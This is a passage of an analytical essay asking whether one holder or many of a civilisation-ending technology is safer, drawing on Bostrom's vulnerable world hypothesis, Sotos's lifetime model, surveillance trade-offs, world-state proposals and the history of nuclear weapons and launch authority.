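It isn't obvious that any of this bears on human survival. Kemp says that most states ended without a wider collapse of society, and he thinks some collapses were good for ordinary people. His argument that domination now threatens humanity therefore depends on a modern collapse being much worse. He compares civilisation to a ladder whose rungs break off as we climb, and says that a plague like the Black Death would probably break our society, though it didn't break medieval Europe. He may be right, since few people today could feed themselves without long supply chains, but we can't tell from the lifetimes of ancient states. Marten Scheffer, who led the 2023 study, nevertheless thinks modern societies can't expect to be immune to what destabilised earlier ones, according to the University of Exeter.

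Kemp's mechanism would also be weaker in a regime where machines did the work and the policing, because a ruler who doesn't need his subjects has less to fear from their discontent.

### Would a secure ruler keep humanity alive?

A secure ruler might be good for survival, since he would live on the same planet as everyone else and would presumably want to stay alive. 80,000 Hours, though worried about concentrated power, accepts several points in its favour. A sole AI developer would have no competitors pushing it to skimp on safety. A sole great power would have no rival great power to fight. Fewer people could misuse a dangerous technology. And a ruler who knew that nobody could remove him would have less reason to torture dissidents or censor the press. Such a regime might last a very long time, so people could lose freedom, variety and moral progress while their descendants became more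 likely to survive.

Wanting to survive does not protect a ruler from dangers he doesn't know about. Mao gained nothing from the famine, and it weakened his position in the party. A fully secure ruler might punish critics less, because they could not threaten him, and he could measure harvests by satellite instead of relying on officials. But he might still reject bad news out of pride, and without rivals he would have less reason to correct himself. He would be less likely than Mao to miss a disaster, but he could still miss one.

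Malevolent rulers are a greater threat to freedom than to survival, since most cruel people want to live. But a ruler's self-interest covers only his own lifetime and the people he needs. If the yearly risk of extinction were 0.1%, he would have a 97% chance of avoiding it during a 30-year reign and might see no reason to make sacrifices to reduce the risk. At that rate, humanity would have only a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years. A ruler who never aged would have more reason to care about the distant future, but if he were dangerous, no successor would replace him and repair the damage.

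A ruler's self-interest is also an unreliable protection for the population once the ruler expects to lose. In March 1945 Hitler ordered the destruction of Germany's remaining industry, bridges and supplies, and Albert Speer, his armaments minister, worked to prevent it. A secure ruler would not be in Hitler's position but could lose that security, and machines built to obey might then carry out the kind of order that Speer resisted.

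The reply is weakest against the danger of a single mistake being made everywhere. A kind and well-informed ruler who wanted humanity to last forever could still make a fatal error, and no other country would be left to carry on or to show a better way. A regime that deliberately kept some places independent enough to do things differently would be safer, but its control would be less concentrated.

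### Getting there and staying there

The danger of a contest for control is a reason not to try to create a regime with that control. Because the contest ends when somebody wins, the danger counts against an existing regime only if the contest starts again when the ruler dies. The table compares these risks using invented numbers. In three of the rows, the contest has a 10% chance of killing everyone.

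| Path | Yearly risk | Chance of surviving 100 years | Chance of surviving 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divided world that never becomes safer | 0.1% | 90% | 37% |
| Divided world that becomes safer after a century | 0.1%, then 0.01% | 90% | 83% |
| Contest, then a safer single ruler | 0.01% | 89% | 81% |
| Contest, then a ruler who is no safer | 0.1% | 81% | 33% |
| Contest, then a more dangerous ruler | 0.2% | 74% | 12% |

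A safer ruler would more than double the chance of surviving 1,000 years compared with a divided world that never improved. But a divided world that reached the same level of safety by itself within a century would have a slightly better chance, because it would avoid the contest. 80,000 Hours similarly argues, without giving numbers, that regulation, agreements between countries and technical progress might control the same risks, so the choice is not simply between a benevolent dictatorship and catastrophe. It is also unsure whether concentrated power would increase or reduce the other dangers of AI overall.

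Even under the safer ruler, the benefit would take about 117 years to outweigh the risk of the contest. Nearly everyone alive during the contest would bear that risk but die before then.

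## Is it safer for many to hold a dangerous technology, or few?

The main argument for keeping a dangerous technology in few hands is that a large group is only as safe as its most reckless member. If a thousand people can each destroy a city, the city may be destroyed even if 999 of them behave perfectly. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has developed this argument in the most detail, and he accepts that acting on it would be dangerous too.

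### A world with one decision-maker

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a "singleton" as a world with a single decision-making body at the highest level. This body must be able to prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its territory, such as taxation. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a very capable machine that enforced a few basic rules and otherwise left people alone. Even a moral code might count if it spread everywhere and its followers enforced it.

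A singleton of any kind could solve problems that arise because nobody can make everyone cooperate. Two countries in an arms race may both want to stop, but neither can safely stop alone. A body with authority over both could order them both to stop. Bostrom thinks it is more likely than not that humanity will eventually form a singleton, partly because people have moved from hunter-gatherer bands to city-states, nations and international organisations.

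He worries mainly that "all the eggs are in one basket". Nobody could emigrate from a bad singleton, no other country would overtake it or show it a better way, and it might last forever.

But a singleton need not have concentrated control, because it could still require many people to agree before a technology is used. A world republic, for example, could require the consent of hundreds of elected representatives. The case for a singleton is a case for having one body hold the technology instead of many, and it leaves open how many people within that body should have to agree to its use.

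### The vulnerable world hypothesis

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom puts down to luck.

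Bostrom illustrates the danger with nuclear weapons. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, but bombs turned out to need materials that are hard to produce. Suppose instead that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. A government might ban nuclear physics, but students would wonder why, and some would guess correctly. It might confiscate glass and batteries, but people would hide them. In the scenario Bostrom calls optimistic, people abandon the cities and live under constant surveillance, and anyone who owns the wrong materials is executed on the spot.

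The vulnerable world hypothesis states that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". Bostrom means a world like ours, in which

- states can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes,
- nothing can reliably make states cooperate when their vital security is at stake, and
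- people and governments have very varied motives, and a few of them, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

"Devastation" means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in the world's economic output that lasts over a decade. Neither implies extinction. The Black Death killed a larger share of Europeans, and Europe recovered. So the hypothesis could be true even if no technology ever threatened human survival. Bostrom says he chose a threshold below extinction because people might reasonably accept drastic measures to avoid much smaller disasters. He considers the truth of the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

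He describes four ways in which a technology could make the world vulnerable.

| Type | How devastation comes about | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Nuclear bombs that anyone can make at home |
| 2a | A few powerful actors have strong reasons to cause it | A nuclear first strike that leaves the enemy unable to reply |
| 2b | A great many people each gain from doing slight damage | Global warming several times worse than the real kind |
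| 0 | A technology that seems worth using carries a hidden danger | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet |

Limiting who holds the technology would help most against home-made bombs. It would do much less to prevent a first strike, since only a few states have large nuclear arsenals already. During the Cold War, each superpower had missiles on submarines that the other couldn't find, so neither could expect to attack without retaliation. If somebody invented a way to track the submarines, two holders might be more dangerous than one, because each would be afraid to let the other strike first. Extreme global warming would call for common rules on emissions, but a treaty with real penalties could set those without giving anyone exclusive control of power stations.

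Limiting how many hold a technology does not by itself reveal a hidden danger. In 1954 American scientists calculated that a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo would release about 6 megatons of energy. It released 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. During the Second World War, scientists on the American bomb project had calculated that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. Bostrom remarks that we were lucky the error was in the Castle Bravo calculation rather than the one about the atmosphere. A single world authority could make such a mistake as easily as anyone else, but with no rival to fear, it might be willing to spend another ten years checking.

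### Watching everyone, and governing every state

Bostrom sees little hope in stopping technological development altogether, which would require ending invention everywhere and might itself be an existential catastrophe. He favours delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, so that the protection arrives first. But if the protection is much harder to invent than the weapon, this only delays the danger. He argues that a general solution requires much stronger policing within countries and much stronger global governance.

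To show what such policing might involve, Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones, AI systems interpret the recordings as they arrive, and an officer reviews anything suspicious and can send a drone or the police. The software blurs intimate body parts, and other people and machines monitor the officers to prevent abuse. He estimates that at about $140 per person per year, the system could cover the world for less than 1% of world GDP.

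If one person anywhere could start a pandemic that killed billions, any country that refused to monitor its citizens would endanger all the others, even if it refused out of respect for privacy. So Bostrom thinks some dangers would also require an institution able to compel every state. It would not have to govern everything, or even be legitimate. Under his hypothesis, a superpower dominant enough to impose protective measures on everyone else in an emergency would be enough.

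Bostrom argues against waiting until somebody invents a technology that destroys civilization by default (a "black ball"), because a reliable surveillance system would take many years to build and the warning might come only days ahead. A laboratory could publish a paper that looks harmless, and a week later a blogger could explain how to turn it into a weapon. International agreements are even slower. The superpowers knew throughout the Cold War that nuclear war might destroy them, yet decades of negotiation produced only limited disarmament.

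The argument about timing is serious, but acting on it would mean building the most powerful instrument of control in history before anyone knows whether it is necessary.

### Sotos's model of how long civilisations last

Sotos (2018), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, puts numbers on the danger of having many holders. John Sotos, a doctor with the California National Guard, wanted to know how long a civilisation can expect to remain able to communicate between the stars. His model has two parameters. *E* is the number of people, groups or states that have the means to end civilisation, and *P* is the chance that any one of them uses it in a given year, whether deliberately or by accident. If they act independently, and the first use always ends civilisation, the chance of surviving *y* years is

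(1 − *P*)^(*E* × *y*)

When *P* is small, civilisation's median survival time is about 0.7 / (*E* × *P*) years, so doubling the number of holders halves it.

Sotos puts *E* at about two today, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia. To estimate how biotechnology might change it, he searched PubMed, a database of medical research, for articles published from 2008 to 2015 on genetic techniques. The articles listed about 1.5 million different authors' names, almost 180,000 of which appeared on five or more articles. He concedes that far fewer people engineer organisms today, but he thinks a few innovations could raise *E* to 10,000 fairly quickly.

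If 10,000 people each had a one-in-ten-million chance of ending civilisation in a given year, civilisation would have a median survival time of about 700 years and a 1% chance of ending within the first ten. With 180,000 such people, the median would fall to about 39 years. Sotos therefore predicts a median of decades to centuries, even on hopeful assumptions about human behaviour. If the number of holders grows by 1% a year, a median of 600 years falls to about 190.

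The weakest assumption is that the first use always ends civilisation. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995, had money and trained scientists, and it tried to spread anthrax in 1993. Nobody is known to have fallen ill, because the cult had grown a harmless strain used in vaccines. If only one attempt in a hundred succeeded, the 39 years would become 3,900. Sotos replies that defences are unreliable, since doctors would have to detect a new disease, develop a remedy and distribute perhaps billions of doses before the disease took hold. That is a good reason to think some attacks might succeed, but it is far from showing that all of them would.

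The model also gives every holder the same *P*, although political leaders face pressures that laboratory scientists don't, such as the fear that a rival will attack first. If two leaders each had a one-in-1,000 chance of ending civilisation in a given year, they would together be slightly more dangerous than 180,000 scientists who each had a one-in-100-million chance. Taking a technology away from the many therefore makes the world safer only if the few who keep it are not so much more likely to use it that this offsets the reduction in the number of holders.

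### One lock or ten keys

The number of holders matters less than what each of them can do alone. Suppose each holder of some technology has a 1% chance of choosing catastrophe in a given year. With a single holder, the yearly risk is 1%. If there are ten holders, any of whom can act alone, and they decide independently, the risk is

1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 9.6%

If all ten must agree, the risk is 0.01^10, or one in a hundred billion billion. So compared with a single holder, ten holders can make the world almost ten times more dangerous or practically remove the danger, depending on whether any one of them can act alone or all must agree.

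The second number is unrealistic because the ten would not be fully independent. They might all see the same false radar warning or trust the same forged document. If there is a 0.2% chance each year that something sways all ten at once, the yearly risk can't fall below 0.2%, however many more people have to agree. That is still a fifth of the risk with a single holder. The chance of lasting a century would be about 82% at that rate, compared with 37% with a single holder and under 0.01% if any of the ten can act alone. If the ten always made the same choice, the yearly risk would be 1% under any rule, the same as with a single holder.

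Requiring everyone's agreement can prevent the holders from using the technology when they need it to stop a disaster. For example, an engineered virus might be the only way to stop another virus. If each of the ten has a 90% chance of consenting to a necessary emergency action, and they again decide independently, all ten will consent only 35% of the time.

| Who must agree | Yearly chance of catastrophe | Chance that a needed emergency action happens |
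|---|---|---|
| One sole holder | 1% | 90% |
| Any one of ten | 9.6% | practically 100% |
| Any seven of ten | 0.2% | 98.7% |
| All ten | 0.2% | 35% |

The last two rows include the shared cause, which accounts for almost all the remaining risk. If an emergency is always fatal when nobody acts, a single holder is safer than ten who must all agree if emergencies come more often than about once in 70 years. But this is a poor argument for a single holder, because requiring seven votes out of ten gives nearly all the protection of unanimity and rarely prevents a necessary action.

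These figures would change if one of the ten could choose the others, as Stalin did, or if the emergency left no time to ask ten people. But when the right response to an emergency is to *stop* using the technology, a veto does no harm, and it is best if any one of the ten can stop it alone.

### When well-meaning people act alone

Holders of a technology can cause a disaster even if none of them wants one. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group of people who all care about the common good, each of whom could take a step that affects everybody. If they all act on their own judgement, somebody will take the step more often than is best. The person who acts tends to be the one who most overestimates its benefits.

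For example, ten scientists might each be deciding whether to publish the genome of a dangerous virus. Publishing would do more harm than good, and each scientist independently has a 90% chance of realising this. A lone scientist would wrongly publish 10% of the time. With ten, it takes only one to make the genome public, and the chance that at least one publishes is 65%.

Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. To counter it, they propose a principle of conformity, which discourages people from acting alone in such cases. The scientists could, for instance, discuss the question and do what the group decides.

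Vetoes create the same problem in reverse. If publishing would do more good than harm, and each of the ten had a 10% chance of wrongly believing otherwise, then requiring all of them to agree would block publication 65% of the time. The decision would now rest with whoever most overestimates the harm.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online reply to a paper by Bostrom and colleagues, notes that they concede the historical record does not clearly support a rule of conformity. This may be because many reformers and scientists did things that most of their contemporaries thought harmful. But most of those actions could be corrected if they turned out badly. A doctor can stop an unpopular treatment when the patients get worse, but a scientist who publishes a genome can't withdraw it from everyone who has copied it. The case for conformity is therefore much stronger for irreversible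 actions than for unpopular ones in general.

### Could the cure be worse than the disease?

Caplan, who put the chance of a lasting world totalitarian government at 5%, warned that exaggerated fears of doomsday might become the excuse for creating one. Uniting the world could then be more dangerous than the threat it was meant to address.

He and Bostrom would need to settle how much a worldwide system of surveillance and government would reduce the risk of devastation, and how likely it is to become a permanent tyranny. Suppose there is a 10% chance that somebody will invent a technology that devastates civilisation by default, and that the system would prevent the devastation nine times out of ten. Building it would then remove nine percentage points of risk. If we consider permanent tyranny as bad as devastation, we should not build a system with more than a 9% chance of becoming a tyranny.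 Nobody knows either figure. Bostrom says that his argument is only as strong as the hypothesis is likely, and that he offers no judgement on the overall balance.

A permanent tyranny would also be worse than losing 15% of the population, because humanity could probably recover from the loss but might never recover from the tyranny. This gives more weight to Caplan's side of the comparison. For somebody who cares only about survival, though, tyranny matters much less than whether the technology could cause extinction.

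In *Democratising Risk* (2024), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp object to a small number of people deciding what counts as a catastrophe. They use the term "response risk" for the danger that efforts to prevent a catastrophe will do more harm than good. They argue that the study of existential risk has relied on moral views that few people share. Under Bostrom's early definition, for example, a society that lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without much new technology would count as an existential catastrophe. Someone who held that view might accept measures that most people would reject in order to protect technological progress.

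They think it is highly risky to give a tiny minority privileged influence over humanity's fate. They want researchers to state their moral assumptions openly, draw on a wider range of people, and use deliberative methods to find out which risks the public would accept.

Public participation would make it harder for a few experts to impose their values, but it might not prevent harsh measures. Bostrom expects that if home-made bombs destroyed a few great cities, there would be strong public support for imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Fear can be one of those causes that sway everyone at once. Democracy would help most if people debated the limits before the emergency and could revisit them afterwards.

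### What surveillance would have to achieve

Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. In a world of eight billion, that is at least 8,000 people. A surveillance system that identified 99.9% of them and wrongly accused only one innocent person in a thousand would still miss eight of them. It would also accuse eight million innocent people, about 1,000 for every person it correctly identified.

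Missing eight might be tolerable if each could destroy a building, but not if each could end civilisation. To have a 99% chance of stopping all 8,000, the system could have no more than about a one in 800,000 chance of missing each one. No police force has come anywhere near this, and it would be hard to test whether one had, since the only proof of failure would be the disaster itself. Most of the 8,000 would never get as far as an attempt, which would make the task easier, but for the worst technologies the system would still have to be almost perfect.

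Even a surveillance system that worked would have drawbacks. Bostrom lists several, including that it could help despots resist rebellion, that an intolerant majority could use it to hunt down unusual ways of living, and that a general dullness might set in if people thought everything they said was recorded. The system would also be a dangerous technology itself. Whoever ran it would know everyone's secrets, including those of the officials meant to supervise them, so the question of whether one holder or many is safer would arise again.

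In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković adds that oppression could enlarge the "apocalyptic residual", the people who want to destroy the world. He names the effect after an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death during the Cultural Revolution and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. Ćirković suggests that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of this group, and that even well-intentioned surveillance could radicalise more people. This is plausible, but his main example is fictional.

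Bostrom's own reasoning suggests that the effect on risk might be small. We don't know how many would-be destroyers it would take to devastate civilisation with a technology nobody has invented yet. It might be one, or a hundred thousand. If each power of ten in between is equally likely, halving the number of would-be destroyers matters only if the number needed lies between the new total and the old one. A factor of two is about 0.3 of a power of ten, so across a range of three to six powers of ten, halving their number cuts the risk by only 5% to 10%, which is also Bostrom's figure. By the same reasoning, doubling their number through oppression would raise the risk by only about as much. This makes Ćirković's warning and his proposed remedy of fighting totalitarianism look less important, although there are many other reasons to fight totalitarianism.

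### Protecting against one technology at a time

A less drastic approach is to identify the hard steps in making a particular weapon and keep them hard. For biological weapons, Bostrom suggests screening people who work in certain laboratories, licensing amateur experiments, and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes it. He would also discourage research on enriching uranium with lasers, because cheaper enrichment would make bombs easier to build but hardly reduce the price of electricity.

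These measures concentrate control, but only over one step, and a government could undo them by changing the licensing rules. The companies that made DNA could refuse a dangerous order, but that wouldn't let them rule anyone. But the measures work only against dangers somebody has foreseen, and no licensing scheme could have dealt with a bomb made of glass, metal and a battery.

Ćirković therefore proposes trying to foresee more of the dangerous technologies. He criticises Bostrom for treating invention as drawing blindly from an urn, and wants researchers to map which technologies are possible, how they depend on one another, and which branches are dangerous, so that people can avoid developing the dangerous ones. He compares this to a mechanic's understanding of a car. The owner sees thousands of mysterious parts, but the mechanic knows roughly how they fit together and which ones tend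 to fail.

The comparison is a little generous, because mechanics learn from cars that have already broken down. A good map of dangerous inventions would also help anyone looking for such inventions, so its makers would have to decide how few people could see it. Still, even a partial map could reduce the need for general surveillance. If researchers knew that a dozen kinds of equipment were essential to the worst weapons, governments could monitor that equipment instead of everybody.

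### A world state or a union of mutual restraint?

People who agree that separate states can't safely hold certain weapons may still disagree about the alternative. Campbell Craig, a scholar of international politics at Cardiff University, argues for a world state in *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma*. He thinks only a state with a monopoly on the weapons of war could permanently end the danger of nuclear war. If any country kept a few bombs, or could secretly build some, it could defy the world government, and the two might then fight.

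He supports this with the failure of international control in 1946, when only the United States had the bomb. An American plan would have put a United Nations agency in charge of atomic materials and inspection. The financier Bernard Baruch then made the terms tougher. The United States would hand over nothing until inspection was complete, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. Stalin expected the Americans to dominate the agency and would never have agreed. The Americans were just as wary, and their Joint Chiefs of Staff said that even a 99% guarantee against Soviet cheating would not be enough.

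Baruch's rule against vetoes shows how hard it is to decide how many parties must agree before an agency can act. A veto would have let the Soviet Union block any action against its own bomb project, making the agency useless, but the rule would have left the Soviets with no protection against an agency run by their rival.

The political scientist Daniel Deudney, whose views Craig sets out to criticise, agrees that nuclear weapons are incompatible with a world of fully independent states. But he thinks a world state with a monopoly of force could become an inescapable tyranny, and might kill its own citizens with no one to stop it. He proposes a union in which states bind one another through strong arms-control institutions and divided powers, with no single ruler above them. Ordinary states need armies and strong executives partly because they have foreign enemies. Deudney argues that a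 world union would have no foreign enemies, so its members could deny it the means to oppress them.

Deudney finds the lack of foreign enemies reassuring, but it is what worries Caplan about a world government. Both could be right, because a union that never acquired an army would have little to oppress people with, but if one of its institutions did acquire one, no outside power could help.

Craig doubts that Deudney's union could form. Deudney wants it to be liberal, and Craig says only the United States could lead such a project, so Russia and China would refuse to join for the same reason Stalin did. To defend itself against them, the union would then have to keep its own nuclear weapons and the hierarchy it was supposed to avoid. Craig concludes that the great powers must compromise on a world state that none of them dominates and that need not be liberal.

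Craig makes a strong case that a few hidden bombs could wreck any weak union. But Russian and American distrust is at least as big a problem for his own solution, and a state designed to be acceptable to autocracies is also less likely to protect people from tyranny. He calls Deudney's fear of tyranny "perfectly justifiable" and says that looking for ways to prevent tyranny would be better than relying on a union that can't work, but he doesn't suggest any.

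The two proposals differ most in what happens if they go wrong. Once countries had given Craig's state all their weapons, they could take power back only through the state's elections, courts or constitution, or if its soldiers refused to obey. Deudney's union would be easier to reverse because its members would keep the ability to restrain one another. But the freedom that protected members from a tyrant might also make disarmament easier to reverse, because a government could use it to leave the union and rebuild its bombs.

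Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, suggested a more limited arrangement in 2026, in which democratic governments would jointly oversee AI. This could begin sooner than a world state because it would not need Russian or Chinese consent, but without that consent it could not stop those countries from building dangerous systems of their own. It might also make them more afraid of falling permanently behind, and so increase the danger of a contest for control.

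Joint oversight would be easier to reverse than a world state in one respect, because voters in each member country could replace the government that represents them. How much this helped would depend on what powers the governments had. If several of them each had to approve the use of the most powerful systems, one bad government could not use those systems alone. If they could only inspect and advise, the company and the country where it kept its computers would still be in control. Since the leading AI models are American, that country would usually be the United States, and its partners would have reason to ask who was really in charge. People outside the member countries, who are most of humanity, would have no vote.

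## What does the record of nuclear weapons show?

Nuclear weapons are the longest test so far of concentrated control over a technology that could end civilisation. For the first four years, only the United States had them. Since then a few governments, now nine, have been able to start a nuclear war, and so far none has.

### Why the American monopoly did not become an empire

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945 and dropped two on Japan in August. These are still the only nuclear attacks in history, and they happened when no other country had nuclear weapons, so a monopoly does not guarantee that a weapon won't be used. After Japan surrendered, though, the United States had four years in which it could have used its monopoly against the Soviet Union, and some people wanted it to. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who later campaigned for nuclear disarmament, argued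 for threatening the Soviets with war unless they accepted international control of the bomb.

The American nuclear monopoly was weaker than it looked. In mid-1946 the United States had about nine bombs, and a team of 39 men needed more than two days to assemble each one. By mid-1948, when the Soviet Union was blockading West Berlin, the United States had about 50. In May 1949 a committee of American officers estimated that an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would kill up to 2.7 million people but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. Meanwhile the Soviet army could probably have overrun much of Western Europe, because most American soldiers had gone home.

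President Harry Truman also disliked the idea of using the bomb again. He told advisers in 1948 that it wiped out women and children and was not an ordinary military weapon. Historians disagree about how much his reluctance mattered compared with the shortage of bombs. Another president might have behaved differently if Truman's reluctance mattered most. If the shortage mattered most, we can learn little from the episode about a leader with plenty of weapons.

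Even a large nuclear stockpile would have been a poor tool for ruling a conquered country. Bombs can destroy cities, but people have to collect taxes and police the streets, so lasting dominance would still have required millions of soldiers.

### What the Baruch Plan offered

In June 1946 the United States offered to give up the bomb under certain conditions. Bernard Baruch's speech to the United Nations, reproduced in full in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous atomic work, starting with the uranium mines. Only the authority could do research on atomic explosives, and it would license and inspect safer activities, such as research reactors. This would make cheating easier to detect, because only the authority could lawfully run certain plants, and inspectors who found anyone else running one would not need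 to work out what it was for.

Baruch also thought the authority should spread its plants and stockpiles around the world, which would stop any one country from having them all. But a country could then seize a plant on its own territory. He thought such a country might need only 12 months to build a bomb, or less if it had prepared in secret, while a country starting from nothing might need several years.

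The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on who should take the first risk. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its mines and factories to foreign inspectors while the United States still had the bomb. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, replied within days with a proposal to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks, which would have required the United States to disarm before anyone could check that the Soviets weren't building bombs of their own.

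They also disagreed about Baruch's rule against vetoes. Baruch said that "the bomb does not wait upon debate", but other delegates privately called the rule unrealistic, according to Time's *Faces to the Sun*. On 31 December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not work without the Soviets, and the US Department of Energy's Office of Scientific and Technical Information says it was a dead letter by early 1947.

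Better terms might not have saved the Baruch Plan. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. They were already rushing to build their own bomb.

### How the monopoly ended

The Soviet Union tested that bomb on 29 August 1949. As recently as July, the CIA had thought mid-1953 was the most likely date. General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime American bomb project, had expected the Soviets to take much longer than that, partly because he thought they lacked good uranium. They found enough at home and in Eastern Europe, and prisoners mined some of it.

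The physicist Klaus Fuchs passed Soviet intelligence the design of the American bomb dropped on Nagasaki, and the first Soviet bomb closely followed it. But stolen plans were useful only to people who could understand them. A paper from the Wilson Center says that the spies did little more than pass material along, and that only Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet project, and a few colleagues could judge it.

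The United States had also kept the secret from its allies. In 1946 Congress ended nuclear cooperation with Britain, which had helped develop the bomb, so Britain built its own and tested it in 1952. France followed in 1960 and China in 1964. Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea have since acquired nuclear weapons, and South Africa built six and later dismantled them.

Other countries can end a monopoly on a dangerous technology within a few years, even when the leader tries to prevent it. The United States kept its arsenal after the Soviet Union built its own, and in 1960 it still had about 18,000 warheads to the Soviet Union's 1,600. But it could no longer attack without risking nuclear retaliation. The Soviet Union did not need to catch up, because even a few bombs that survived an American attack could destroy American cities. If a technology let the leader disarm its rivals, a smaller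 copy of the leader's arsenal might be of little use to them.

The spread of nuclear weapons also gave most people no more control over them. The Soviet government gained control, but Soviet citizens did not, and people in countries without the bomb now faced two governments that could destroy them instead of one. The end of the American monopoly led to an arms race that nobody has managed to undo.

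### Who can order a launch, and who can stop one

Truman first claimed sole authority over the bomb to stop its use. Groves drafted the order to bomb Hiroshima, and the secretary of war and the army's chief of staff approved it. According to *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), Truman had little to do with the order, although he could have prevented the attack. The day after the bombing of Nagasaki, he told the military not to drop another bomb without his express permission. A 1948 policy paper then let the president decide to use atomic weapons whenever he thought it necessary. This authority now allows the president alone to start a nuclear war.

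To order a nuclear strike, a president contacts a military command centre, chooses an attack and proves his identity with a code printed on a card. The centre can send the order to the launch crews in about a minute. Crews can launch land-based missiles two minutes after receiving the order and submarine missiles after about 15 minutes, and nobody can recall the missiles once they are launched.

A few refusals would not necessarily stop a launch. Each squadron of 50 land-based missiles has five crews of two officers, and votes from any two crews are enough to launch. If each crew independently had a 50% chance of refusing, there would still be an 81% chance of a launch. Because a launch requires two crews but no more, the system guards well against an officer who wants to start a war by himself but poorly against a president who wants to start one.

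No one in the Defense Department, Congress or the courts can lawfully block the president's order to use nuclear weapons (Union of Concerned Scientists, *Whose Finger Is on the Button?*, 2017). Officers must refuse an illegal order, but military lawyers review the standard attack plans in advance, so a junior officer would find it hard to argue that an order to carry one out was illegal.

Senior officers would have more scope to object if the president ordered an attack without warning. General Robert Kehler, who once commanded America's nuclear forces, told Knight-Boyle that officers should respond by asking for more information, not by refusing. Officials have occasionally gone further. In 1974 the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, worried about Richard Nixon's behaviour, told officers to check any launch order with him or Henry Kissinger. In January 2021, during Donald Trump's last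 weeks in office, General Mark Milley similarly asked officers to call him.

War on the Rocks' *Donald Trump and Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* argues that informal resistance like this restrains an irrational president better than new laws would. That may be true, but nobody can know in advance whether an official willing to resist will be in office, or whether officers will listen to him. A president can also replace officials he expects to resist.

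Outsiders know less about the other nuclear states. Sterre van Buuren's *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* cites a 2010 study that found that the executive was in charge in every state for which information was available. Israel requires two people to authorise a launch, while in France two officers verify the president's order. The British prime minister writes secret letters telling submarine captains what to do if an attack destroys the government. In Russia, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff have briefcases like the president's, but it is unclear whether the president needs their consent. A 2022 North Korean law gives Kim Jong Un sole command and provides for an automatic nuclear strike if an enemy attacks the command system.

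The usual defence of giving one person the power to launch nuclear weapons is speed. *The Finger on the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019) describes a tension between preventing accidental or unauthorised launches and ensuring that a leader can always launch, even during a surprise attack. An American president who learned of incoming missiles might have less than ten minutes to decide.

But a quick decision is necessary only for retaliation, and not always then. The American government estimated in 1985 that if the Soviets attacked Europe, it would have two or three days to decide whether to use nuclear weapons first. That is enough time to consult a committee of legislators or judges. Submarines can survive a first strike and retaliate days or weeks later, and India plans for a delayed response. Fast missiles are therefore a reason to let one person order some kinds of retaliation, when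 that person might not survive the attack, but they are not a reason to let one person start a nuclear war.

### Guardians and monarchs

In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985), the political scientist Robert Dahl argued that democracies had already handed nuclear decisions to experts, without much debate about whether they should. He called rule by experts "guardianship", after the philosopher-rulers in Plato's *Republic*. Leaving nuclear strategy to experts may seem sensible because the subject is complicated and secret.

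Dahl thought guardians would need moral judgement and good intentions as well as technical knowledge. Knowing how accurate a missile is doesn't qualify an engineer to decide how many foreign civilians a country should be willing to kill, or how much risk it should run to protect an ally. Dahl suggested choosing about a thousand citizens at random to study such questions for a year with help from experts. This might improve policy, but it could not help a president who has ten minutes to decide.

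The literary scholar Elaine Scarry is more concerned that nuclear weapons let governments wage war without the consent of the people who would otherwise have to fight. In *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014) she argues that a president's sole control of nuclear weapons violates the American constitution, which gives Congress the power to declare war. She also reads the right to bear arms as a way of distributing military power across the population. In a conventional war, a government needs millions of people to enlist, make weapons and keep fighting, and each of them can refuse. A government can wage nuclear war with very few people, and the war may be over before anyone else can object.

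Hume made the same point about a sultan's dependence on his guards, but here the ruler needs far fewer people to cooperate. This argument doesn't depend on how judges read the constitution, so it applies equally to countries with no right to bear arms. But the need for mass consent has not reliably prevented war, since millions of soldiers consented to fight in 1914.

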